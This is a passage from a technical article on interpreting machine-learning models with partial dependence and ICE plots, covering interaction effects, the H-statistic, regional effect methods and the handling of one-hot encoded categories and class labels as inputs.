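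A ranking can also leave out features that matter. Some are important for only one class, as sex was for homemakers in the occupation model, so Friedman advised looking at importance for each class separately. Two nearly identical features may share the splits in a set of trees and each receive about half the importance that one would have had alone. A feature may have a large effect for very few people. If it raises the probability of default from 0.1 to 0.9 for one applicant in 100 and does nothing for the rest, the average rise is 0.008. It would rank below a feature that adds 0.02 for everyone if features were ranked by average change.

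The choice of features to plot should also depend on the purpose of the analysis. A lender that must show a regulator how its model treats age needs the plot for age even if age comes last in the ranking.

Other tools help analysts search through more plots. *PDPilot* ranks and filters PDPs and ICE plots, and groups ICE curves with similar shapes. Its developers studied how seven practitioners used it, which is enough people to find design problems but too few to show that the tool helps people reach better conclusions.

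*Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that selects interesting plots automatically and lets several features change together along one line. For example, the horizontal axis could represent an increase of 2 in debt for every increase of 10 in income. The plot needs only one curve, whether it involves two features or 20. But it shows the output only along that line, so the choice of direction matters a great deal.

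Choosing which pairs to plot takes a separate search, because the two most important features may interact little, while a lower-ranked one may change the effect of the top feature. The R package *vivid* (2022) arranges single-feature plots, pair plots and scatterplots in a matrix, and its compact version keeps only the pairs with high interaction scores. Some of the people interviewed for *EUCA* asked to choose their own pairs and have the system point out the ones that matter.

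## What averaging hides: interactions between features

A flat partial dependence curve can mean that a feature has no effect on the model's output, or that it has large effects that cancel out. Suppose a lender's model gives half the applicants a default probability of 0.2 for a short loan and 0.6 for a long one, and the reverse for the other half. The average is 0.4 for both lengths, so the curve is flat, although switching between a short and a long loan changes every applicant's probability by 0.4.

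How much the two groups' effects cancel out depends on the mix of applicants. If the first group made up three-quarters of the dataset, the same model's curve would show a moderate rise, from 0.3 to 0.5, even though the other quarter of applicants would still have a much lower probability with a long loan.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation. They drew 1,000 rows with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome from

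Y = 0.2·X₁ − 5·X₂ + 10·X₂·I(X₃ ≥ 0) + noise.

The term I(X₃ ≥ 0) is 1 when X₃ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The slope for X₂ is therefore −5 in about half the rows and +5 in the rest, so the average slope is about zero. The researchers fitted boosted trees to these data, and the PDP for X₂ suggested no meaningful relationship between X₂ and the predictions. Their ICE plot, which has one line per row, showed nearly straight lines that either rose or fell.

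The PDP for X₃ was also flat, because moving X₃ from below zero to above it changes the outcome by 10·X₂, which is positive for half the rows and negative for the others. A plot of X₂ and X₃ together would show the pattern clearly, but an analyst who picks pairs from the features with the steepest single curves would not draw it. Some importance scores have the same weakness. Greenwell and two co-authors proposed one in 2018 that measures how much a feature's partial dependence curve varies, and Molnar warns in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* that it misses effects that work through interactions. For the formula above, the score would be zero for X₂ and X₃, and X₁ would rank first even though it has by far the smallest effect.

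### Three bits and six flat plots

In that simulation, a two-feature plot reveals the interaction, but in the next example even two-feature plots fail to show it. A classifier has three independent input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The true class is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1, and the classifier always predicts it correctly.

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
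| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With bit 1 set to 0 in every row, the output is 1 when the other two bits differ, and with bit 1 set to 1, the output is 1 when they are equal. Each happens half the time, so the curve for bit 1 is flat at 0.5, as are the curves for bits 2 and 3. In a two-feature plot, with two bits fixed, the remaining bit alone decides the output, which is 1 half the time. All four points of each two-feature plot are therefore also at 0.5.

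A classifier that always returns 0.5 has the same six plots, and so does one that returns 1 when an even number of bits are 1, even though that classifier is wrong in every row. One- and two-feature plots therefore do not determine a classifier, even if the analyst draws all of them and the averages are exact.

The reason is easier to see in a formula. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be −1 for a bit of 0 and +1 for a bit of 1. The classifier is then

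f = ½ + ½·s₁·s₂·s₃.

Averaging over any one bit turns the product into zero, because that bit is −1 as often as +1, so only a plot of all three bits shows it. The table has eight separate outputs, but the six plots together determine only seven quantities: the overall average, one difference for each bit and one interaction for each pair. With ten bits, plots of single bits and pairs would determine 56 quantities out of 1,024.

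Any model can be written as a constant plus a term for each feature and terms for pairs, triples and larger sets of features. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) define these terms so that a feature's PD equals the constant plus that feature's own term. A single-feature plot therefore carries no information about the feature's interactions. A pair plot adds the term for that pair, but none for triples.

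Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities doesn't help, so the probability scale isn't the cause. If the classifier returned 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0, the log-odds would be 2.20 and −2.20, and all six plots would be flat at 0. Allowing three features per plot would solve this case, but the plots would take longer to compute and be harder to read, as the previous section described. Even then, the same rule with four bits would produce only flat plots.

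Such exact cancellation must be rare in practice, and some models could hardly learn it. Decision trees usually grow by choosing the single split that brings the largest immediate improvement. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) explains that this fails when two features matter only in combination, because neither improves the predictions by itself and the tree will probably split on other features instead. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) proves a bound for the two-bit version of the rule, known as XOR. With 100 features, only two of them relevant, and up to about 7 million rows, the expected squared error of such a tree is at least half that of a constant prediction. But if the relevant bits are the only features, a tree that keeps splitting will still learn the rule.

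### The H-statistic

Instead of looking for interactions by eye, an analyst can measure them. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, use the fact that if two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate curves. The H-statistic measures the departure from this sum. After shifting every function so that its average over the data is zero, they define it for features j and k as

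H²_jk = Σ [f_jk(x_ij, x_ik) − f_j(x_ij) − f_k(x_ik)]² / Σ f_jk(x_ij, x_ik)²,

where both sums run over the rows i. The result is the share of the variance of the pair's partial dependence that the two single curves don't explain. Another version tests one feature against all the others at once:

H²_j = Σ [f(x_i) − f_j(x_ij) − f_−j(x_i,−j)]² / Σ f(x_i)².

Here f_−j is the partial dependence on every feature except j. If feature j doesn't interact with any other feature, the model is the sum of f_−j and the partial dependence on j, so H²_j is zero.

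The loan model from the first section has only two features, so both formulas give the same value. After centring, the difference between the output and the sum of the two curves is 0.05 for applicants A and B, −0.10 for C, and 0 for the other three. The squares of these differences add up to 0.015 and the squares of the centred outputs to 0.30, so H² = 0.05. This seems small, given how much more income matters for applicants with large debts. One reason is that the sums cover only recorded applicants, none of whom has both a high income and a large debt. Over all 36 combinations of the recorded incomes and debts, H² would be 0.15.

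In the three-bit example, the centred output is always −½ or ½, while every single and pair function is zero. For each bit against the others, the numerator and the denominator are equal, so H²_j = 1, the sign of a pure interaction. For each pair, the formula gives 0/0. The statistic shows that every bit interacts with something, but it doesn't identify what. With only three bits one could guess. But suppose a classifier had six bits and followed

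f = ½ + ¼·s₁·s₂·s₃ + ¼·s₄·s₅·s₆.

Each bit would then have H²_j = 0.5 and every pair would again give 0/0, so these values would not show which three bits interact. Friedman and Popescu also define a three-feature version, which would identify both triples, but with many features there are thousands of triples to check.

Dividing by the variance of the pair's own partial dependence also makes H² depend on the size of the main effects. For example, if two independent features are each equally likely to be −1 or +1 and the model is a·x₁ + a·x₂ + x₁·x₂, then H² = 1/(2a² + 1). This is 0.33 when a is 1 and 0.98 when a is 0.1, although the interaction is the same. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, found this problem in simulations too. In one, H was close to 1 for two pairs of features, although one interaction was twice as strong as the other. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing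 by the variance of the whole model's output if the aim is to find interactions that matter for the predictions. For the pairs in the three-bit example, this changes the undefined value to 0, which could lead an analyst to stop looking too soon.

A value above zero may also be noise. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) reports positive values even for a feature that neither influenced the outcome nor correlated with the other features. To judge how large a value could arise by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit a model without interactions, generate artificial outcomes from it, train the original kind of model on those outcomes and recompute the statistic. They repeat this several times and compare the results with the value from the real data. The comparison is worth making, but it requires retraining the model each time.

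### Individual curves and known groups

ICE curves reveal cancellation because they show each row separately. For bit 1 in the three-bit example, a row's line rises from 0 to 1 if bits 2 and 3 are equal and falls from 1 to 0 if they differ. The lines form an X, which shows that the effect of bit 1 varies but not what it depends on.

In real data, the lines also start at many different heights, which makes differences in slope hard to see. Goldstein and colleagues therefore proposed the centred ICE plot. It subtracts from each curve its own value at a reference point v₀, usually the feature's lowest or highest recorded value:

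c_i(v) = f(v, x_C^(i)) − f(v₀, x_C^(i)).

All the curves then meet at zero, and a curve's height at v shows how much the output has changed from its value at the reference point. But the plot no longer shows the starting levels, so a probability that rises from 0.01 to 0.11 looks the same as one that rises from 0.50 to 0.60, although the first has become 11 times as large.

They tried the plot on data from a clinical trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted the severity of depression after 15 weeks from the treatment and 37 other features. The PDP for treatment was flat, but in the centred ICE plot, switching from therapy to the drug changed individual predictions by −3 to +3 points on the depression scale, a spread almost 20% as wide as the range of recorded scores. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that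 the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

Crossing lines can also result from noise in the training data. Goldstein and colleagues test for this by hiding the real plot among 19 others, each from a model trained on artificial data without the interaction. If a viewer can pick out the real one, the result is significant at the 5% level. The plot from the depression trial was easy to pick out, but a similar plot for the acidity of white wine was not, so the evidence for an interaction in the wine data was much weaker.

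Colouring the lines helps only if the analyst chooses the right feature. Colouring the lines for bit 1 by the value of bit 2 would give two rising and two falling lines in each colour. Grouping them by whether bits 2 and 3 are equal would separate the rising lines from the falling ones, but the data has no column for this.

If a likely grouping is known in advance, it is simpler to compute a separate PDP for each group. Molnar's example uses a random forest and a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a penguin is female, given its body measurements. Across all the penguins, the predicted probability falls as body mass rises. Molnar then repeats the calculation for each species, using only that species' rows. The predicted probability again falls with body mass for Adelie and Gentoo penguins, but body mass makes little difference for Chinstraps.

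The pooled curve is exactly the average of the three species' curves, weighted by the number of penguins of each species, so the Chinstraps only make it somewhat less steep. For the logistic regression, the differences between species may come entirely from converting log-odds to probabilities, and redrawing the curves in log-odds would show whether they do.

Each group's curve is still an average, so effects can cancel within a group. In the three-bit example, splitting the rows by bit 2 leaves the curve for bit 1 flat in both groups. Splitting by bits 2 and 3 together gives four groups with steep curves, two rising and two falling. Finding the right groups by hand takes luck or prior knowledge.

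### Searching for the groups

Regional effect methods automate this search. REPID, the method that Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio introduced in 2022, works on one feature at a time:

1. Compute the feature's ICE curves, and subtract from each curve its own average height.
2. Measure how much the curves differ in shape, by adding up their squared distances from the average curve at every grid point.
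3. Try splitting the rows at every value of every other feature, and keep the split that leaves the least variation within the two groups.
4. Repeat within each group until the improvement is too small compared with that of the previous split, or until the groups reach a minimum size.
5. Average the ICE curves in each final group, which gives one regional curve per group.

In a simulation with 500 rows, the true slope for X₂ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on X₃ and on the sign of X₁. REPID split the data first on X₃ and then split both resulting groups on X₁. These splits removed 97.5% of the variation between the ICE curves.

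Herbinger and colleagues also applied the method to a classifier trained on data from 891 Titanic passengers to predict who survived. The ordinary PDP for age falls from birth to about age 20 and is flat after that. The regional curves differ by sex, passenger class and fare. The probability of survival drops steeply from birth to between age 20 and 30 for men in the middle and lower classes, but is high at every age for women who paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class. These curves are much more informative than the single average, but about a third of the variation between passengers remains within the groups.

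REPID can give each feature a different set of groups, which makes the results hard to combine. GADGET, from the 2023 paper by Herbinger and colleagues, looks for groups that suit several features at once. They tested it on a simulation much like Goldstein's, in which the slope for X₁ is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of X₃. With a neural network trained on 500 rows, GADGET split the data at X₃ = −0.003 and removed about 99% of the variation. The search was less reliable when the two features had a correlation of 0.9. In 30 runs with a neural network, the version based on partial dependence split first on the wrong feature 30% of the time.

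The same paper proves that GADGET removes all the variation if it can split on every feature involved in the interactions and makes enough splits. In practice, a stopping rule ends the search early. When REPID examines bit 1 in the three-bit example, splitting on bit 2 or bit 3 alone doesn't reduce the variation at all. The search therefore stops with one group and a flat curve, although two rounds of splits would have removed all the variation. REPID shares this weakness with ordinary decision trees because it also judges each split by its immediate benefit.

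GADGET can solve the example if the analyst lets it split on the same three bits whose curves it examines. Splitting on bit 1 leaves one value of bit 1 in each group, so the curves for bit 1 have no variation left. This removes a third of the total variation, and splitting both groups on bit 2 removes the rest. In the four final groups, bit 3 has a steep curve that rises in two groups and falls in the other two, but bits 1 and 2 have only one point per group. Which bit keeps its curve depends on how the software breaks ties.

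*LUCID* (2026) reports a related failure in a different task, measuring the importance of a feature whose distribution depends on an XOR of two others. A method that partitions the data with a tree missed the pattern, and a method that searches many alternative sets of trees came closest to the correct values. A less greedy search might therefore help regional methods too, though it would take longer.

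Some interactions don't divide into groups. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, give an example in which the effect of the hour on electricity use changes smoothly with temperature. Splitting the data into regions turns this gradual change into a few abrupt steps. The SAILS method instead estimates the feature's slope for each row and models these slopes as a sum of smooth curves, one for each of the other features. Each curve shows the form of a two-way interaction. But a sum of separate curves can't represent the three-bit rule, in which the effect of bit 1 depends on the product s₂·s₃. They acknowledge this limit for interactions of three or more features and recommend checking how well the curves fit the slopes, which would at least give a warning.

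Regional curves can also serve as the model itself. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes CALM, a model that adds up one curve per feature and chooses each curve according to the values of other features. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, 8 am adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Across ten classification datasets, CALM was never less accurate than models with a single curve per feature, but boosted trees were more accurate than CALM on four. CALM accepts a split only if the variation falls by more than 5%, so its search would also fail on the three-bit rule.

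The CALM researchers also tested whether people can read these curves. They asked 25 participants how changing the hour would affect predicted rentals, once with regional curves and once with a single curve plus heatmaps for pairs of features. Participants answered only 54% of the questions correctly with the regional curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The study did not balance the order of the two displays across participants, so practice may account for some of the gap.

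## Categories split into 0/1 columns

One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature, such as a loan applicant's home status, with an indicator column of 0s and 1s for each category. Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants rent, 30% own their homes outright and 20% have a mortgage. To make a partial dependence plot for the "own" column, the software overwrites that column in every row and leaves the "rent" and "mortgage" columns unchanged.

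| Recorded status | Share of rows | Columns (rent, own, mortgage) | With "own" set to 1 | With "own" set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 50% | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Own | 30% | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Mortgage | 20% | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Setting "own" to 1 puts 70% of the rows in two categories at once, and setting it to 0 leaves 30% in none. The two shares add up to 100% for any mix of applicants, so half of the altered rows behind the plot describe applicants who can't exist. Correlated features also lead to odd rows, but a larger dataset might include some of those. Correctly encoded data will never include an applicant who both rents and owns, so there is no evidence for the model's output on such a row.

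The resulting errors can be large. Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, uses a logistic regression to predict diabetes for 10,335 people in a US health survey. Age enters as six groups, with a 0/1 column for each group except the youngest. An older command in the statistics program Stata sets the column for people aged 70 or over to 1 and leaves the other age columns at their averages. It gives an otherwise average person of that age a 32.1% risk of diabetes. With the other age columns correctly set to 0, the risk is 11.1%. The command's inputs describe someone who is 70 or over and also 28% of a person in their sixties, 12% of a person in their fifties and so on, which adds 1.33 to the log-odds. A PDP overwrites the column row by row instead of using averages, but this doesn't fix the error. With the same coefficients, and with race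 and sex at their averages, it would put the risk at about 36%.

### Identical predictions, different plots

Two models can agree on every possible applicant and still have completely different plots for the "own" column. Both of these models add up log-odds, and home status is their only input:

| | Intercept | Rent | Own | Mortgage | Log-odds for a renter, an owner and a mortgage holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
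| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| Model 2 | −5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1, 0, −1 |

Both models give default probabilities of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27 for the three groups. But when "own" changes from 0 to 1 in every row, the average log-odds stay the same in Model 1 and rise by 5 in Model 2. On the probability scale, Model 1's plot is flat at 0.57, while Model 2's rises from 0.42 to 0.85.

Any other slope is possible too. Exactly one of the three columns is 1 for every real applicant, so adding a number c to all three coefficients and subtracting c from the intercept doesn't change the prediction for any real applicant, but it changes the slope of the "own" plot by c. Statisticians call such coefficients non-identifiable, because the data can't determine them.

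Comparing columns is safer in this example. In both models, the rise for "rent" exceeds the rise for "own" by 1, which is the true difference between renters and owners. However, this works only because the models are additive in log-odds, and someone who looks only at the "own" plot can't make the comparison.

Most software selects one version through regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients during training. Ridge regularisation penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, usually leaving out the intercept. That sum is 2 for Model 1 and 77 for Model 2, so ridge favours Model 1. Among versions with the same predictions, the penalty is smallest when the block's coefficients sum to zero. The coefficient for "own" is then the owners' log-odds minus the unweighted average of the categories' log-odds. Here that difference is 0, so the plot is flat even though owners differ from both other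 groups.

If the lender adds a fourth category, for applicants who live with family, and their log-odds are 4, the average over the categories rises from 0 to 1 and the coefficient for "own" drops from 0 to −1. The "own" plot now slopes down, although the predictions for the original three categories haven't changed. The slope also depends on the type of penalty. Lasso penalises absolute values, so it centres the coefficients on their median instead of their average. With only the original three categories, but log-odds of 4 instead of 1 for renters, the "own" plot would fall by 1 under ridge and stay flat under lasso. Regularisation therefore makes the slope reproducible, but the slope for "own" still depends on the other categories and the choice of penalty.

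### The same problem in trees

Decision trees have an order of splits rather than coefficients that can be shifted. For example, a tree might first check the "rent" column and give renters a default probability of 0.4. For everyone else, it might then check "own" and give 0.1 if the column is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0.

With "own" set to 1, renters stay at 0.4 and everyone else gets 0.1, so the average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. With "own" set to 0, the average is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30. The plot shows a gap of 0.05, but owners really differ from renters by 0.3 and from mortgage holders by 0.1. The gap is smaller than either difference because half the applicants rent, and the tree doesn't use the "own" column for them.

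Five other trees with two splits make exactly the same predictions for real applicants:

| First split | Second split | Average with "own" at 0 | Average with "own" at 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Own | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Rent | Mortgage | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Own | Rent | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Own | Mortgage | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| Mortgage | Own | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| Mortgage | Rent | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

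Two of the trees never use the "own" column, because an applicant who neither rents nor has a mortgage must be an owner. Their plots for that column are flat, which an analyst could easily mistake for evidence that owning a home makes no difference. A random forest contains many trees with different orders of splits, so its plot combines rows like these. Retraining the forest with another random seed may change the plot but hardly change the predictions for real applicants.

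### Dropped columns, fractions and pairs of columns

Many analysts leave out one of the columns, since the others determine it. The category without a column becomes the reference category and is coded as all zeros. According to the scikit-learn reference page for *OneHotEncoder*, dropping a column is useful where perfectly collinear columns cause problems, as in linear regression without regularisation, but it can bias a model with a penalty because the categories are no longer treated equally. The encoder keeps every column by default.

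Dropping one column gives a linear model a unique set of coefficients. Without the "rent" column, the log-odds model has an intercept of 1 and coefficients of −1 for "own" and −2 for "mortgage". The "own" plot then falls by 1, which is the correct difference between owners and renters. If the analyst drops "mortgage" instead, the plot rises by 1, the correct difference between owners and mortgage holders. Both plots are labeled "own", so readers need to know which category is missing. The heights of the plot are still wrong. When "rent" is dropped, for example, setting "own" to 1 leaves the 20% with mortgages in two categories.

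A row of zeros can also mean that a category was absent from the training data, because the scikit-learn encoder has an option that encodes such categories as all zeros. If "rent" is the reference category, an applicant with a new status, such as living in employer housing, then gets the same encoding as a renter.

Values between 0 and 1 cause a further problem. Many programs join the two points with a line, as they would for income, but no applicant can have a value of 0.4 in the owner column. A logistic regression returns a probability for that value anyway, and a tree that splits at 0.5 treats it as 0. Storing the categories as whole numbers in a single column avoids impossible combinations but increases the risk of fractions. Suppose a column contains codes from 0 to 199 for 200 employers, and the software evaluates it at 100 evenly spaced points. Only the first and last points are real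 codes. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.partial_dependence* avoids this by evaluating any column the user has marked as categorical only at values found in the data. According to a comment in the code, even spacing makes no sense for categories.

Plotting two columns together, such as "own" against "mortgage", gives four cells, and the (1, 1) cell is impossible for everyone. If the model also includes the "rent" column, half of the rows behind each of the other three cells are impossible too. If "rent" is the dropped reference category, those three cells are correct and the analyst only has to delete the (1, 1) cell: (0, 0) sets everyone to renting, (1, 0) to owning and (0, 1) to having a mortgage.

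### Setting the whole block at once

The same idea works for any number of categories. For each category, the analyst overwrites the whole block of columns in every row with that category's pattern, and then averages the outputs. For category k this gives

PD(k) = (1/n) Σ f(e_k, x_C^(i)), summed over i = 1, …, n,

where e_k is the pattern with a 1 in column k and 0 in the others, and x_C^(i) contains the features outside the block. If the encoder has dropped a column, the reference category gets the pattern of all zeros. A thread on the Stata forum Statalist, *Average marginal effects for factor variables using margins*, works through the case of three levels. Setting the variable to level 2 means giving its columns the values 0, 1 and 0 in every row, including the rows originally at level 3.

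For home status, the result is three numbers. Models 1 and 2 both give log-odds of 1, 0 and −1, and all six trees give probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The differences between the models disappear because every row now has a pattern that a real applicant could have. In a model with other inputs, each number would be an average over the applicants' recorded incomes, debts and so on.

The numbers belong in a bar chart with one bar per category. The difference between any two bars compares two named groups, with no hidden reference category. The bars can be in any order, although accumulated local effects, an alternative to partial dependence, require the categories to be ordered. In Williams's diabetes model, the six age groups have a natural order, and the predicted risk rises with age when race and sex are held at their averages: 0.6%, 1.2%, 3.2%, 5.4%, 8.3% and 11.1%.

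A variable with two categories needs no correction if it occupies a single column. Williams gives the example of race, which the survey data divide into Black respondents and everyone else. A version of the model with age in years predicts an average risk of 8.4% if every row is set to Black and 4.4% if no row is. The difference for individuals ranges from 0.6 to 10.8 percentage points, so averages shown as bars can leave out as much variation as averages shown as curves. By default, scikit-learn's encoder makes two columns even for a two-category variable, but the option `drop="if_binary"` reduces them to one.

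A bar chart of this kind stays within the limit of two features per plot, even when the block contains dozens of columns. The limit comes from the number of axes and grid points, and a block needs only one axis. Ten indicator columns have 1,024 possible patterns of 0s and 1s, but only ten are valid, so the plot has ten bars. Two categorical variables make an ordinary heatmap. The example in the scikit-learn gallery plots four seasons against three types of weather in 12 cells.

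Counting variables instead of columns also shortens the list of possible plots. A model with 10 numeric features and four categorical variables of five categories each has 30 columns and 435 pairs of columns, but only 14 variables and 91 pairs of variables. Forty of the column pairs would plot two categories of the same variable against each other.

A group of numeric features has too many valid patterns to list, so *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) proposes plotting the output against a weighted sum of a few features in the group. A one-hot block doesn't need such a summary, because the plot can show every valid pattern.

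Adding up results from separate columns does not give the same answer as setting the whole block at once. For the tree that splits on "rent" and then "own", switching each column from 0 to 1 changes the average by +0.23 for "rent", −0.05 for "own" and 0 for "mortgage". No simple sum or difference of these numbers gives the true gaps of 0.3 and 0.1. Shapley values, which divide a single prediction into contributions from each feature, have a similar problem. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) shows that the value for a categorical variable equals the value for all its indicator columns treated as one unit. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that adding up the values of the columns gives the value of the variable.

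### How software handles categories

The most reliable approach is to overwrite the original column before encoding. In scikit-learn, the analyst can combine the encoder and model in a pipeline and pass it to the plotting function with the raw table, where home status is still a single column of words. The function writes "own" in every row, and the encoder converts each "own" into a valid 0/1 pattern before the model receives it. For columns listed in the categorical_features parameter, scikit-learn draws bars, or a heatmap for a pair.

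Scikit-learn's gallery example trains two models of hourly bicycle rentals this way. A neural network receives seven of the variables as 54 one-hot indicator columns, while a boosted model receives the same variables as whole-number codes. The same plotting code works for both because it refers only to names such as "season" and "hour". The plots for both models have their lowest bars for spring and rain, and peaks at around 7 am and 6 pm. Plots of the 54 separate columns could not have compared the models, because the boosted model has no such columns.

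This design followed from a discussion that glemaitre (2019) opened in *Enhancement for partial dependence plot*, a request on scikit-learn's development site. A contributor asked how users should specify a variable spread over several columns. The developers decided to assume that users would pass raw data with the encoder inside the pipeline, and deliberately did not support grouping columns that users had already encoded. The contributor pointed out that users could still compute partial dependence for individual 0/1 columns. Someone who encodes the table first can still get the misleading single-column plot.

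Scikit-learn added support for categorical features in partial dependence plots in November 2022. A plot can show two categorical features together, but not one categorical and one numeric feature, a restriction that contributors discussed in *ENH Extend PDP for nominal categorical features*. For a mixed pair, an analyst can set every row to the same category, draw the numeric feature's curve, and repeat this for each category.

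Using a pipeline can also change the scale of the plot. Scikit-learn uses the "recursion" method for some tree-based models but not for pipelines, even those that contain a boosted classifier, so the axis shows probabilities by default instead of log-odds.

The Python library PDPbox handles data that are already in one-hot form. The user lists the columns in a block, and PDPbox sets each one to 1 in turn and the rest to 0. The project's introduction, PDPbox's *python partial dependence plot toolbox*, describes this as a "proper way to handle one-hot encoding features". However, if the analyst has dropped one category's column, the plot omits that category. In 2021, a user called risk_hunter asked about a variable with six areas, A to F, after dropping the column for A before training. The plot showed every area except A, whose pattern is all zeros. No one answered the question, but an analyst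 can easily compute the missing value by hand by setting all five columns to 0 in every row and averaging the predictions. PDPbox's latest version dates from June 2023, according to piwheels' *PDPbox* page.

Encoding after overwriting also helps when other columns strictly depend on each other, such as age and age squared. Williams includes both in another version of the diabetes model. The older Stata command sets age to 70 but leaves age squared at its average of 2,559 instead of 4,900, and returns a risk of 37.3%. The newer margins command recomputes the square and returns 10.3%. The same error occurs in a PDP if the data table contains age squared as a separate column, but not if the pipeline calculates the square from age.

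### Rare categories and related variables

Even when the whole block of columns is set correctly, the model may have learned from very few examples of a category. Scikit-learn's bicycle example merges the only sampled hour of heavy rain into the ordinary rain category. Without this merge, the heavy-rain bar would still average predictions over every row in the dataset, as the other bars do, but the model would have had at most one hour of heavy rain to learn from. Printing the number of recorded rows in each category under its bar makes this visible.

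Software handles rare categories in different ways. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes an interactive program for examining models. The program plots only a feature's most common values and draws no plot for features such as ID numbers, where every value is different. This keeps the chart readable but can hide a small group that an analyst needs to check. The scikit-learn encoder can instead combine all categories below a chosen frequency into one column. If it does this inside a pipeline, a plot of the raw variable then shows bars of identical height for the combined categories. The encoder makes the heights equal, so they are not evidence that the groups behave alike.

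Rare categories can also distort importance rankings. Greenwell et al.'s importance score for a categorical variable is the difference between the highest and lowest bars, divided by four. As Molnar notes in *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, this kind of score gives a value with one row as much weight as a value with many. If the bars for three home statuses are at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.075. Adding a fourth status, "other", with only one applicant and a bar at 0.9 raises the score to 0.20.

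Setting the whole block still leaves the features outside it unchanged. The bicycle data have separate variables for season and month, so setting the season to summer creates summer days in January. They also have variables for the day of the week, holidays and working days, so setting every row to a working day creates working Sundays. scikit-learn warns that the example may create meaningless rows like these. Where one variable determines another, the analyst can change both together, for example by plotting the month and having the code set the matching season. Home status and income are harder to handle. Owners may tend to earn more than renters, but no rule gives the income a particular renter would have as an owner, so the bar for owning uses everyone's recorded income.

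## When the class label itself is an input

In an ordinary classifier, the class is an output. The iris model, for example, takes petal measurements and returns a probability for each of three species. The training table may store the species as three indicator columns, but the model learns to predict these columns rather than using them as inputs.

Some models take a class label as an input. Some boosting algorithms, for example, take a row x and a class k and return one number, such as the probability that x belongs to k. Classifier chains feed the labels they have already predicted to later classifiers, and analysts sometimes leave the true label among the inputs by mistake. In all these cases, software will still draw a PDP for the label and for every other feature, but the plots can be badly misleading.

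### One row for every class

AdaBoost is a boosting method for two classes that gives more weight in each round to the rows it has misclassified so far. In *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*, Schapire and Singer (1999) extended it to K classes with AdaBoost.MH, which replaces each training row with K copies, each with a different class name. The outcome to predict is +1 if the original row belongs to the named class and −1 otherwise. A row can belong to several classes, like a news article about both politics and sports. If each row has only one class, the prediction is the class with the highest score.

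*Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) describes the class name as an additional "feature". It points out that a path through a tree that never splits on this feature adds the same amount to every class's score, so it doesn't affect the decision. A model that only adds one term for each feature and one for the label would therefore predict the same class for every row. To predict different classes for different rows, a model needs interactions between the label and the other features.

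### Why the curves are flat

Suppose the model returns p_k(x) for the input (x, k), and the K probabilities sum to 1 for every x. The dataset has N original rows, each repeated once per class. To plot an ordinary feature, the software sets it to v in all N × K rows and averages the outputs:

PD(v) = (1/NK) Σ_i Σ_k p_k(v, x_C^(i)) = (1/NK) Σ_i 1 = 1/K.

The inner sum is 1 for every row and every value of v, so the curve is flat at 1/K, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten. A plot of two or more features is also flat at 1/K, as long as the label isn't one of them.

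The loan model from the first section shows how much this can hide. With the class as an input, the six applicants become 12 rows, six for the probability of default and six for the probability of repayment.

| | Income set to 20 | Income set to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the "default" rows | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average over the "repayment" rows | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average over all 12 rows | 0.50 | 0.50 |

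The model still predicts four times as many defaults at the lower income, but the income curve is flat at 0.50.

The classifier's accuracy does not affect whether these plots are flat. In a five-class simulation, Friedman and colleagues found an error rate of 19% for one boosting method and 32% for two others. If all three methods took the class as an input and returned probabilities that summed to 1, every plot of an ordinary feature would be flat at 0.2.

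The label's own plot doesn't show what distinguishes likely defaulters. With the other features as recorded, its bars for the loan model are 0.30 for default and 0.70 for repayment, which are the average predicted shares of the two classes.

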